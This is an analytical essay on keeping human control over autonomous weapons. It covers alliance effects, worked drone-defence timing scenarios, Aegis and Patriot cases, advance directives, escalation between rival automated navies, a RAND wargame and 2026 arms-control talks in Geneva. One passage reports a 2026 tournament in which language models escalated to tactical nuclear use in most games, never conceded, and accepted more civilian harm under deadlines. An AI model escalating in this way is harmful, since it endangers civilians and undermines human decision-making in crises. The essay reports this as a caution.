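A democracy that delegates lethal decisions to machines can also lose the help of its allies. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written before most of today's systems existed, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that faster combat leaves allied leaders less time to debate and compromise. Leaders may also distrust systems whose decisions nobody can explain. An enemy could use AI to spread false information that makes allies suspect one another of planning to back out. For example, a fake video of an American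 drone killing Polish civilians would be more believable if everyone knew that such drones chose their own targets.

If allies object strongly enough, a democracy may lose more deterrence by delegating than it gains. Suppose delegation raises an attacker's estimate of the democracy's will from 0.4 to 0.5, but an ally closes its airbases in protest and capability falls from 0.8 to 0.45. The chance of a response drops from 32 to 22.5 per cent, below the threshold. These numbers are again illustrative, and Lin-Greenberg's argument rests on theories of alliances, not on cases in which an ally withdrew over autonomous weapons.

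Allies may also disagree about how much human control they want. Drones have crossed into Latvia from the direction of Russia, and it might trust a partner whose weapons fire at once more than one that has to consult first. A country that hosts airbases far behind the front may worry more about a machine's mistakes, for which it could share the blame. Lin-Greenberg's point about time applies even if NATO keeps a person in every decision, because fast Russian weapons would leave allied leaders just as little time to talk.

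## Moving the human decision earlier or higher

A commander who expects an attack can decide what to shoot before it begins. The main practical reply from defenders of human control is that people should decide earlier, by setting limits before an attack, or at a higher level, by approving a whole defence instead of each shot. If this works, the argument's fifth premise is false, because a redesign would recover the lost time and still leave a person in real control.

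### Twenty drones and a van

A hypothetical attack is one way to test the proposals. Twenty attack drones fly low towards a military base at 50 metres a second. Radar detects them at 2,500 metres, 50 seconds before they would arrive. Software needs the first 10 seconds to track and classify them. They come within range of the base's guns at 1,500 metres, 20 seconds after detection. The guns destroy one drone a second, so they need 20 of the remaining 30 seconds to destroy them all.

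A civilian road crosses the guns' line of fire. A van enters that line 28 seconds after detection and takes eight seconds to cross it. If the guns pause while it crosses, they still have 22 seconds of firing, enough for all 20 drones.

An officer who spends six seconds approving each shot can start at 10 seconds and approve six shots before the drones arrive. The other 14 drones get through. The officer may also be too busy with the drones to notice the van.

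### Automatic defence with a person watching

Aegis, the combat system on most large American warships, entered service on the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga* in 1983. It cuts the time between detecting and engaging a threat to "seconds", according to Watermolen (2025) in *The shield of the fleet*, an article for the US Navy. Operators normally select the weapon, and the computer calculates when and where to intercept. Aegis also has an automatic mode, as does the land-based Patriot system. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, points out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that both systems can quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

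People therefore make two decisions. The captain decides whether to switch the system to automatic, and the crew decides whether to stop it once it is running. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, called the crew's part "command by negation" in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis*. He said Aegis could in theory always have run by itself, and that its use depended on how much crews trusted it. He added that there was "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". Calabrese was promoting his company's product, but the Navy's description supports his point about timing.

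At the base, the officer can switch the guns to automatic with one six-second decision, 16 seconds after detection and before the drones come into range. The guns would then destroy all 20 drones by 40 seconds after detection. The van is less safe, because if the officer sees it only as it enters the line of fire and takes four seconds to stop the guns, they fire across the road during that time. They can resume once the van has gone and finish at 44 seconds.

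A stop control also fails if the crew misunderstands what the system will do. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare, and the system fired automatically, causing the Patriot's second friendly-fire shootdown of the war. According to an account cited by the advocacy group ARI, the director either did not know that the order would trigger an engagement or forgot under pressure.

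Leaving each shot to the crew has also led to disaster. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Work attributes the shootdown to overloaded commanders, who were dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once near a commercial air route. He thinks better automation for combining the data might have prevented it. A captain choosing between automatic and manual control therefore risks a different kind of mistake with each.

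### Permission given in advance

A commander can also authorise a weapon to attack one class of target in a set area for a set time. The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, sat anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. It ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Nobody had to approve the attack at that point, but the commander could foresee almost everything that mattered, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

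Developers designed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) after the 1991 Gulf War for a harder job, finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. The tests succeeded, but Work says the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared mistaken attacks, especially over larger areas and longer searches. A data link could have let an operator check each target, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

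A calculation with invented numbers shows why area matters. Suppose there is one civilian lorry for every two square miles, and the software mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher. A weapon that inspects all 62 square miles meets 31 lorries. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 27 per cent. A weapon confined to a box of six square miles meets three lorries, and the chance is about 3 per cent. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so the commander controls most of the risk by choosing the size of the box.

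The philosopher Kate Devitt proposes a formal document for such permissions. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls it an advance control directive. A commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast engagements until people could follow each decision, then set out what the system may and may not do. The directive would cover nine subjects, including:

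- the conditions in which the system works
- the missions it may carry out
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
- who is responsible for each function
- the records it must keep for later review.

The commander who signs the directive would need to know the system intimately. More senior commanders would need to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. Devitt argues that a commander who signed after receiving only selected facts could not be morally responsible for the result.

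Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. She warns that these directives often fail. Much of the medical evidence does not link them to better outcomes, because patients' conditions change quickly and the documents cannot cover every combination of illness and treatment. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that people are able to plan for, and that the machine will not revise what was agreed. This addresses the machine's behaviour, but the enemy and nearby civilians can still do something nobody planned for.

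For the base, a directive might let the guns fire for one night at up to 30 flying objects of a certain size and speed, and require them to pause whenever a camera detects a vehicle in the line of fire. The guns would destroy eight drones before the van arrived, pause, and destroy the other 12 by the 48-second mark. Both the base and the van would be safe if the camera recognised the van and whoever wrote the directive had remembered to allow for traffic on the road.

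If heavy traffic blocked the line of fire for 25 of the 30 seconds, the guns would stop only five drones, and an enemy who knew the rule could attack at rush hour. The commander could add an exception for a base in danger of being overwhelmed, but would then have to decide beforehand how much risk to impose on people using the road.

Instructions like these also have to be precise. A 2020 presentation from the US Naval Postgraduate School proposed giving robots only orders that legally culpable people can understand and robots can reliably carry out. An order to pause when a vehicle is in the line of fire could meet that test, but an order to "use proportionate force" could not, because people could interpret it differently and no engineer could check whether the guns had carried it out.

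Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that approval of the final strike comes too late. By then the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person with few real choices. They want designers to guide the software much earlier by translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape every automated step. Policy, the mission's aim and other lasting elements would stay stable while the software adjusted its faster reactions to conditions. Their diagnosis is persuasive and applies to any software that prepares a list of targets. But the remedy is still abstract, since they do not show how an engineer would turn concern for a passing van into a number or test whether the number was right.

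### Changing the person's role by phase

Annett and Giordano would also move people between roles as a conflict develops. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) gives each role a purpose. A person in the loop provides legal clarity and controls escalation when a decision commits the country to a course of action. A person on the loop lets machines act quickly but can still intervene. A person "near the loop" influences the machine's objectives, its thresholds and how it frames choices.

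The Breaking Defense essay, published three months later, uses "near the loop" differently, to mean that AI works within a defined niche and people move in or on the loop as circumstances require. Neither definition specifies whether anyone can stop a particular shot.

A navy might require an officer to approve any shot at a ship during a crisis, then switch to supervised automatic fire once war had begun. That would remove the approval delay during the fighting but keep human approval while a mistake could still start the war. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human approval at set escalation thresholds. It calls for deeper human involvement when the risk is high and allows more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short.

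Their advice is harder to apply when a situation is both risky and urgent, as at the base. An earlier account of their model, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies, is stricter about lethal force. It gives machines more latitude in sorting intelligence but requires immediate human approval for choosing and engaging targets. If the officer had to approve fire on each drone, the guns would stop only six of the 20.

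Planning by phase also assumes that somebody notices when the phase has changed. If the swarm approaches on a night that had seemed peaceful, a duty officer with the authority to switch modes can do so in six seconds. If the officer first has to spend a minute reaching a superior for permission, the drones arrive before the mode is switched. The plan therefore works against a surprise attack only if someone watching the radar has the authority to switch modes.

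### Automating what people can undo

Another approach lets machines take steps that people can reverse and requires human approval for the rest. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls for rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects. It contrasts software that automatically repairs a flaw in an isolated computer with software that selects people to kill. The essay states only the general principle, but it can be applied to the base.

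Once the software has classified the drones, it could sound a siren and turn the traffic lights on the road red without human approval. If the classification was wrong, these steps would cause only a short traffic jam. The officer would meanwhile take six seconds to approve fire against the whole group. The van would stop short of the line of fire, and the guns would destroy all 20 drones by the 40-second mark.

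The same approach could give a ship's crew more time. In the earlier example of a missile 30 seconds away, tracking took 8 seconds and the officer then had only 10 seconds to decide. If the interceptor could destroy itself in flight, the ship could launch it first, and the officer would have until just before impact to decide whether to abort. That would allow nearly 22 seconds, enough for three separate approvals instead of one, but not for eight.

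Such a system also needs a default in case the officer does nothing. If the interceptor continues unless the officer stops it, the officer is on the loop. If it destroys itself unless the officer approves the attack, the officer is in the loop, even though the launch was automatic.

Acts that look reversible may not be. An operator can switch off a jammer, but a drone it has disabled may already have fallen on the road. A ship's crew can stop aiming its radar at an aircraft, but the pilot may already have taken this as the start of an attack and fired. Designers would have to judge each automatic step by its likely effects where it is used, some of which depend on how an opponent reacts.

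### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Operational commanders could waive the delay but would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defences that must fire without delay, such as the Trophy system, which protects vehicles from rockets, and guns that shoot down mortar shells. Commanders could require a longer delay when many civilians were present or the target was especially ambiguous.

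The driver studies described earlier supplied the lower end of ARI's range. For the upper end, ARI cites research on identifying friends and enemies in combat, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. But that research concerned out-of-date information, not too much time to think. Five seconds also looks short, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds and made the mistake. ARI accepts that its rule might not have prevented the shootdown and presents the delay as a precondition for good judgment, alongside training and better displays.

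A better justification for ARI's proposal is that it would give Congress a record of when and why commanders removed human review. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander can often use an automatic mode without giving a reason for each use. ARI's law would make human review the default, so a commander would need an exclusion or a waiver to remove it.

At the base, the wait does not delay firing. The software recommends firing at 10 seconds and the wait ends at 15, five seconds before the drones come into range. If the drones appeared from behind a hill 300 metres away, they would arrive in six seconds, and the wait would leave at most one second to fire. ARI's exclusion for defences against incoming munitions might then apply, but the five-second rule covers attacks on "people or platforms", and a drone that explodes on impact could be either a platform or a munition.

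The five-second delay does little to protect the van, which reaches the line of fire 13 seconds after the delay ends. The officer also has to review 20 recommendations in those five seconds, which leaves a quarter of a second for each. ARI acknowledges that the rule would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that fire at machine speed. The disadvantage would be slight for slower decisions, such as a strike that takes several minutes.

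### Saving both the base and the van

The table assumes the original 50 seconds of warning and, except where it mentions heavy traffic, a single van.

| Design | Who decides, and when | Drones destroyed | The van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approvals | An officer, for each drone | 6 | Safe only if the officer notices it |
| Supervised automatic fire | An officer switches modes at 16 seconds and can stop the guns | 20 | Exposed for 4 seconds |
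| Advance limits | A commander, before the attack | 20, or 5 in heavy traffic | Safe if the camera recognises it |
| Role set by phase | A commander sets the plan and an officer switches modes | 20 if the switch comes in time, 6 if not | Exposed for 4 seconds after a switch |
| Reversible steps automated | Software closes the road and an officer approves the group | 20 | Stops before the line of fire |
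| Five-second minimum | An officer reviews the group between 10 and 15 seconds | 20 | The delay does not protect it |

A base could combine several of these. Its commander could set limits in advance, let software close the road, and have an officer watch with a stop control. The guns would lose no useful time, and the van would have three protections instead of one. The fifth premise looks false for this kind of defence.

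The result depends on the warning time and the target. With six seconds of warning, only decisions made beforehand can help. The guns also defend a known place against objects flying towards it. A drone searching a town for enemy soldiers has no such clues, and closing a road would not help it identify them.

### Control in name only

The Cipher Brief essay argues that human supervisors add little protection unless they repeat the AI's work, which gives up much of its speed. When supervisors are under pressure, their review then becomes a formality.

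The essay compares this with an arrangement at Microsoft that the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2025. Engineers in China maintained American government computer systems, and "digital escorts" in the United States entered the changes for them. This satisfied the rule that an American be present, but the escorts often did not understand the code well enough to recognise a harmful change.

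In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, replies to the critics that a person can control a machine without checking all of its work, just as a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. The comparison holds only if the person can notice the machine's mistakes, as a conductor can hear a wrong note. The officer at the base has a way to do this, because the camera shows the road independently of the software that tracks the drones. An officer who sees only the software's label, "hostile, 94 per cent", has no way to tell if it is wrong.

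DiNapoli also thinks a person can control a swarm of drones without following each one. If reports show that some drones have acted against the person's intent, the person can correct the rest. He compares this to stopping a microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. But some of the popcorn has burnt by then, and a swarm attacking people may already have killed someone by mistake. This kind of supervision therefore suits situations where an early error does little harm.

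The Cipher Brief essay recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until human review is meaningful, or admitting that the machine decides and designing controls accordingly. Limits set in advance fit the second option, under which more of the responsibility would fall on the developers, testers and commanders who decided what the machine could do.

Annett and Giordano worry that responsibility will spread so widely that nobody can say who was at fault. DiNapoli proposes tracing the error to its source. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If several men in the area wore blue hats, the commander's instructions were too broad. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, its designers or testers may be at fault. Investigators could tell which error occurred only if the system had kept good records.

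They would also need to be willing to look beyond the crew. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody responsible for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences.

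### Judging civilian harm before it happens

Critics of autonomous weapons object that a commander cannot lawfully judge an attack before knowing its circumstances. The law of war requires *distinction*, which means directing attacks only at military targets. It also requires *proportionality*, which makes an attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the expected military advantage, according to the Pentagon's manual, quoted by DiNapoli. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

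Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, wrote in 2003 that the person at the end of the chain should make the last assessment of proportionality. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law imposes a duty to consider the human cost, and that a calculation cannot replace that consideration. On this view, a commander who signed a directive on Monday has not considered the human cost of striking a van that appears on Thursday.

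Commanders can often deal with distinction in advance by choosing the type of target. An object flying at a warship at 900 metres a second is too fast to be a civilian aircraft, so that judgement can be made before any attack. Proportionality is harder to judge in advance because it can change within seconds. An attack on a missile launcher may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a crowded clinic.

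Advance approval can meet much of this objection if the attack would remain proportionate in every situation the limits allow. Guns that cannot fire across an occupied road may pass that test. A drone that can search a whole town for two hours probably fails, because its commander has approved attacks at a clinic as well as in a field. Tighter limits would make the approval easier to defend, but the drone would reach fewer targets. Ordinary weapons raise a milder form of the same problem, since people can walk into a building after a cruise missile has been launched at it.

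DiNapoli thinks that AI may come to apply distinction and proportionality better than people do, but he fears that it will do no more than these rules require. In his example, an autonomous drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded street, waits until they reach a quieter one, and then fires, killing the fighters and several bystanders. The attack may be lawful, but a person might have waited one more block, where there would have been no civilians, though a tired soldier might not. Engineers could program a drone to look for a safer moment, but they would have to think of this before the mission.

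### The case for dropping "the loop"

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using "the loop" as its test, partly because people can define the loop as broadly or narrowly as they like. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but on the loop if it is only the control of speed. An officer who switches 20 guns to automatic is in the loop for the decision to defend the base but on the loop for each shot.

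The label also sets no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on counts as being in the loop, even without knowing what the light means. The label draws attention away from designers and testers too, whose choices may matter more than the operator's. DiNapoli's final objection is that it leads people to start with the machine and then look for where to fit the person, when the machine should serve human purposes from the start.

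DiNapoli would ask instead whether a person can "understand and shape" what the system does. People could exercise this control while designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control at one stage would require more at another. A parent who has taught a child to stop at the kerb can let the child walk ahead, but may need to hold the hand of a neighbour's child they haven't taught. He would apply the standard to software that finds and recommends targets, as well as to weapons.

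This describes the base's defences better than saying whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. Engineers tested the camera, a commander set the limits and an officer watched the road, so anyone who considered only one of them would miss most of the human control. This description also explains how a weapon could be under human control even though nobody approved its last shot.

But DiNapoli's standard is easier to satisfy than most versions of meaningful human control. He compares definitions from four organisations, three of which require some ability to intervene while the weapon is operating. He drops that requirement because many countries already use weapons that would fail it. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control once a weapon is choosing its own targets.

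DiNapoli's standard also does not specify how much control at one stage can make up for less at another, such as how many hours of testing would justify removing the officer who watches the road, or how much supervision would make up for a camera that misses one van in 50. He defends this flexibility by comparing it to the "reasonable person" standard in civil law, which courts have made more precise by ruling on thousands of accidents and publishing their reasons. Military mistakes are rarer, and armed forces keep many of the details secret, so a flexible standard could stay vague for a long time. A military in a hurry could then count almost any amount of testing as human control.

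## Agreeing with rivals to keep people in control

A democracy that keeps people in control of lethal decisions is at a disadvantage only if its rival does not. Many campaigners for human control therefore want an agreement that would slow both sides equally. Rivals have a selfish reason to consider one, because two automatic systems can react to each other faster than either side's leaders can stop them.

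### A fight nobody ordered

Suppose two hostile navies, Blue and Red, patrol opposite sides of a strait. Each has set its uncrewed craft to respond to threats without waiting for human approval.

1. At 0 seconds, a Red surveillance drone that has lost its satellite signal drifts across the line Blue defends.
2. At 4 seconds, an uncrewed Blue boat detects the drone and points a targeting radar at it.
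3. At 7 seconds, Red's software classes the radar beam as the start of an attack and sends an armed drone at the boat.
4. At 25 seconds, the armed drone destroys the boat.
5. At 31 seconds, other Blue boats fire missiles at the crewed ship that launched the drone.
6. At 75 seconds, a missile hits the ship and kills sailors.

An officer on the ship might need 30 seconds to work out what was happening and another minute to reach a commander, which is too long. Each machine followed a rule that its owner considered defensive. Blue's admirals would say Red destroyed a boat for switching on a radar, while Red's would say Blue killed sailors over a lost drone. This is *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows because one side reads the other's act as more hostile than intended.

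Rival navies' automated weapons could escalate a clash by reacting to one another. Something similar but less severe happened in stock markets in May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no authority can order two rival navies to stop.

A person on either side could stop this chain of events. If an officer had to approve Red's armed drone at step 3, the officer might notice that the first drone had strayed and accept its loss. But if Blue really had been attacking, the approval step would have delayed Red's response. One side's caution therefore protects both sides, but only the cautious side risks responding late to a real attack.

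A rough calculation shows how much the risk falls when a second side is also cautious. Suppose the two navies' craft meet ten times a day, and one meeting in 1,000 would start such a chain if nobody stepped in. Without anyone stepping in, the chance of at least one chain in a year is about 97 per cent. If one side has a person who stops nine chains in ten, the chance falls to 31 per cent. If both sides have such a person, and the two people's mistakes are unrelated, it is under 4 per cent.

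### RAND's wargame

RAND published a wargame on this problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the scenario, which Wong described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems.

In December 2020, Junichi Fukuda recounted the moves for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyber-attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because China's carriers were not very modern. China only watched as American and Japanese warships with fully automatic missile defences then exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan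 controls and China claims.

Next, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

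Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. She said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

The United States and Japan had people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the work at the front, while China left many decisions to AI but had more people in the line of fire. According to Fukuda, RAND judged the allied approach less likely to lead to escalation, because people could intervene and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. But it also left the allies reacting to China, which decided when to escalate.

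That last finding gives some support to the claim that democracies would lose, since the side with people in charge gave up the initiative and then withdrew. However, Fukuda's account does not link the fleets' losses to slow approval. RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's lessons, but several moves look more like results of misunderstanding. The Americans could not interpret the blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft carried little risk. The allies sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable.

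RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. Other players might have ignored the cargo ship or negotiated after the blockade failed. The two sides differed in who made decisions and in who was exposed to attack, so a single game cannot show which difference mattered more.

### Language models as crisis leaders

Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals countries send in a crisis, especially signals that they want to calm it. Recent experiments with language models suggest that a machine can understand a signal and still escalate.

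*AI Arms and Influence* describes a 2026 tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which credible threats led two copies of Claude to escalate. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents intended and whether to believe them, but at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Drinkall's models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on.

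These results are poor predictions of how a government advised by AI would act, because the models faced no real losses and might have played more calmly with a different scenario or set of instructions. The effect of the deadline is still worrying. Staff who turn to AI when time is short may get more aggressive advice than the same model gave in an unhurried exercise.

### How AI might calm a crisis

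Some scholars think AI could make accidental war less likely. Horowitz, writing about nuclear forces, points out that the dangers of AI may make leaders more careful about where they use it. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and miss its errors. Later, it may work better than they believe. The aim is for trust to match performance, so the same system could be dangerous in its early years and stabilising afterwards.

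Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that much more capable AI could supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements, and be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead people to misjudge an opponent. They still think a race to build such systems would be very dangerous. Rivals could disagree about how AI had changed the balance of power, and both could go to war expecting to win. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks a machine programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials avoided.

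Better information would help most where leaders have hours or days to use it. An AI that compared Red's movements with past exercises could keep Blue's government from ordering a needless alert. In the strait, such an AI would help only if it ran on the boats and drones and could recognise a lost drone within three seconds.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easiest to promise human control over nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States did so in a joint paper in 2022. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists all four countries as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. The other nuclear-armed states, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are not on his list. In June 2025 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged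 every nuclear power to make the same commitment.

The 2024 statement shows that the United States and China can agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, because automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. The statement's wording would also allow a president with minutes to decide to rely entirely on an AI's reading of the radar data, as long as the president gave the order.

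### The Political Declaration and the summits

For conventional weapons, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Governments that endorse it agree to test their systems rigorously, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is voluntary and does not require anyone to approve individual strikes. Horowitz counts 60 endorsements and regards the declaration as a start on shared norms. Neither China nor Russia was among the endorsers, so it mainly coordinates countries that do not expect to fight one another.

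REAIM is a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China endorsed the declaration at the first summit in The Hague in 2023 but not the one in Seoul in 2024, which the United States and more than 60 other countries signed. At the third summit, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed.

American policy also changed. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in December 2025. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6. Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi also voted against it, and China abstained.

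### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. By 2025 most states had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross held that the law of war already requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance, as Bruun and colleagues recount.

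The experts went through the draft again in March 2026, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, and finished in the early hours of 5 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and removed requirements that people review targets identified by AI before an attack and that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed meetings.

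Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the text lost its references to design, development and traceability (the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a decision). But the text still affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, a position Washington had resisted a year earlier. That affirmation may help anyone drafting a treaty, though "control" could still mean very little.

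In November a review conference had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By about two in the morning, "protocol", the convention's word for a binding agreement, had been replaced with "instrument". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions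 had been removed.

The experts will therefore develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

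Russia's conduct in Geneva supports the premise that rivals will not hold back, but the United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. While the United States opposes negotiating such rules, it cannot learn whether China would accept them.

The states that want a treaty could write one on their own, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It might discourage companies and allies from supplying autonomous weapons. But if the United States, Russia and China stayed out, the treaty would mostly bind countries that were already willing to limit these weapons, and the speed disadvantage would remain.

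### A setting that inspectors cannot see

Even governments willing to keep people in control would struggle to verify that their rivals were doing the same. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on one line in a settings file. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". To signal resolve, players in RAND's wargame changed how autonomous their systems were, which works only if the other side knows about the change.

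Inspectors could ask to read the software, but few militaries would agree, because an enemy that knows how a weapon identifies targets can learn to fool it. A United Nations transcript shows that during the expert talks, Türkiye asked for the record to state that nothing in the final report required countries to share source code or training data. A government could also show inspectors one version of the software and install another the next day.

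Inspections would not have to be perfect to be useful. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government does better by keeping human control if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose it starts at 40 per cent and an inspection finds nothing wrong. Let h be the chance that a cheating rival would pass the inspection, and assume that an honest one always passes. The government's confidence becomes

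0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6h)

If cheats pass nine times in ten, confidence rises only to 43 per cent, and the government should still delegate. If they pass three times in ten, it rises to 69 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent when two-thirds of cheats pass, so an inspection that caught just over a third of them would be enough for the government not to delegate. But this confidence applies only to the day of the inspection, because a rival can change the setting that night.

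### Rules that outsiders can check

One answer is to limit behaviour that outsiders can observe. Blue and Red could agree to keep all uncrewed craft at least 20 kilometres from the middle of the strait. Radar and satellites could check this whatever setting the craft were on. A lost drone drifting at 50 metres a second would take nearly seven minutes to reach the middle, long enough for an officer to notice and warn the other side. They could also keep uncrewed weapons away from crewed ships, since the first deaths changed the course of RAND's wargame. Such limits would also restrict remotely controlled craft, which navies may not want to give up, and would lapse once a war began.

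Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give militaries a forum for sharing information about where they deploy systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US–Chinese talks about incidents at sea. A telephone call could not have interrupted the 75-second exchange in the strait, but it could have prevented the next one if Red's commander had explained, before Blue's government chose how to respond, that the first drone was lost.

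Some rules may be worth following even if a rival refuses. In 2024 Breaking Defense reported on a wargame by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected them or agreed and then cheated, because the rules would still make accidents and unwanted escalation less likely. A rule for passing another vessel safely takes away little fighting power, unlike a rule that an officer must approve every shot.

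Shared testing rules would address how a machine behaves. Blue and Red could agree on a set of test scenarios, including a lost drone, a radar beam and a ferry that strays off course, and each could show the other that its craft held fire. The trials would not establish who approves a strike, and they would cover only the version tested, but they could expose a rule like the one at step 3 before it led to any deaths. The words "predictable" and "reliable" would have given such trials a basis in the Geneva text, and traceability would have helped investigators after an incident.

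### Building weapons in order to limit them

Hill and Gerras want arms control but think a state must have autonomous weapons before it can influence the terms. The best precedent for their view is probably the treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate over similar Soviet ones. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap both sides' missiles, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 under inspection. Moscow might have conceded much less if NATO had had nothing to trade.

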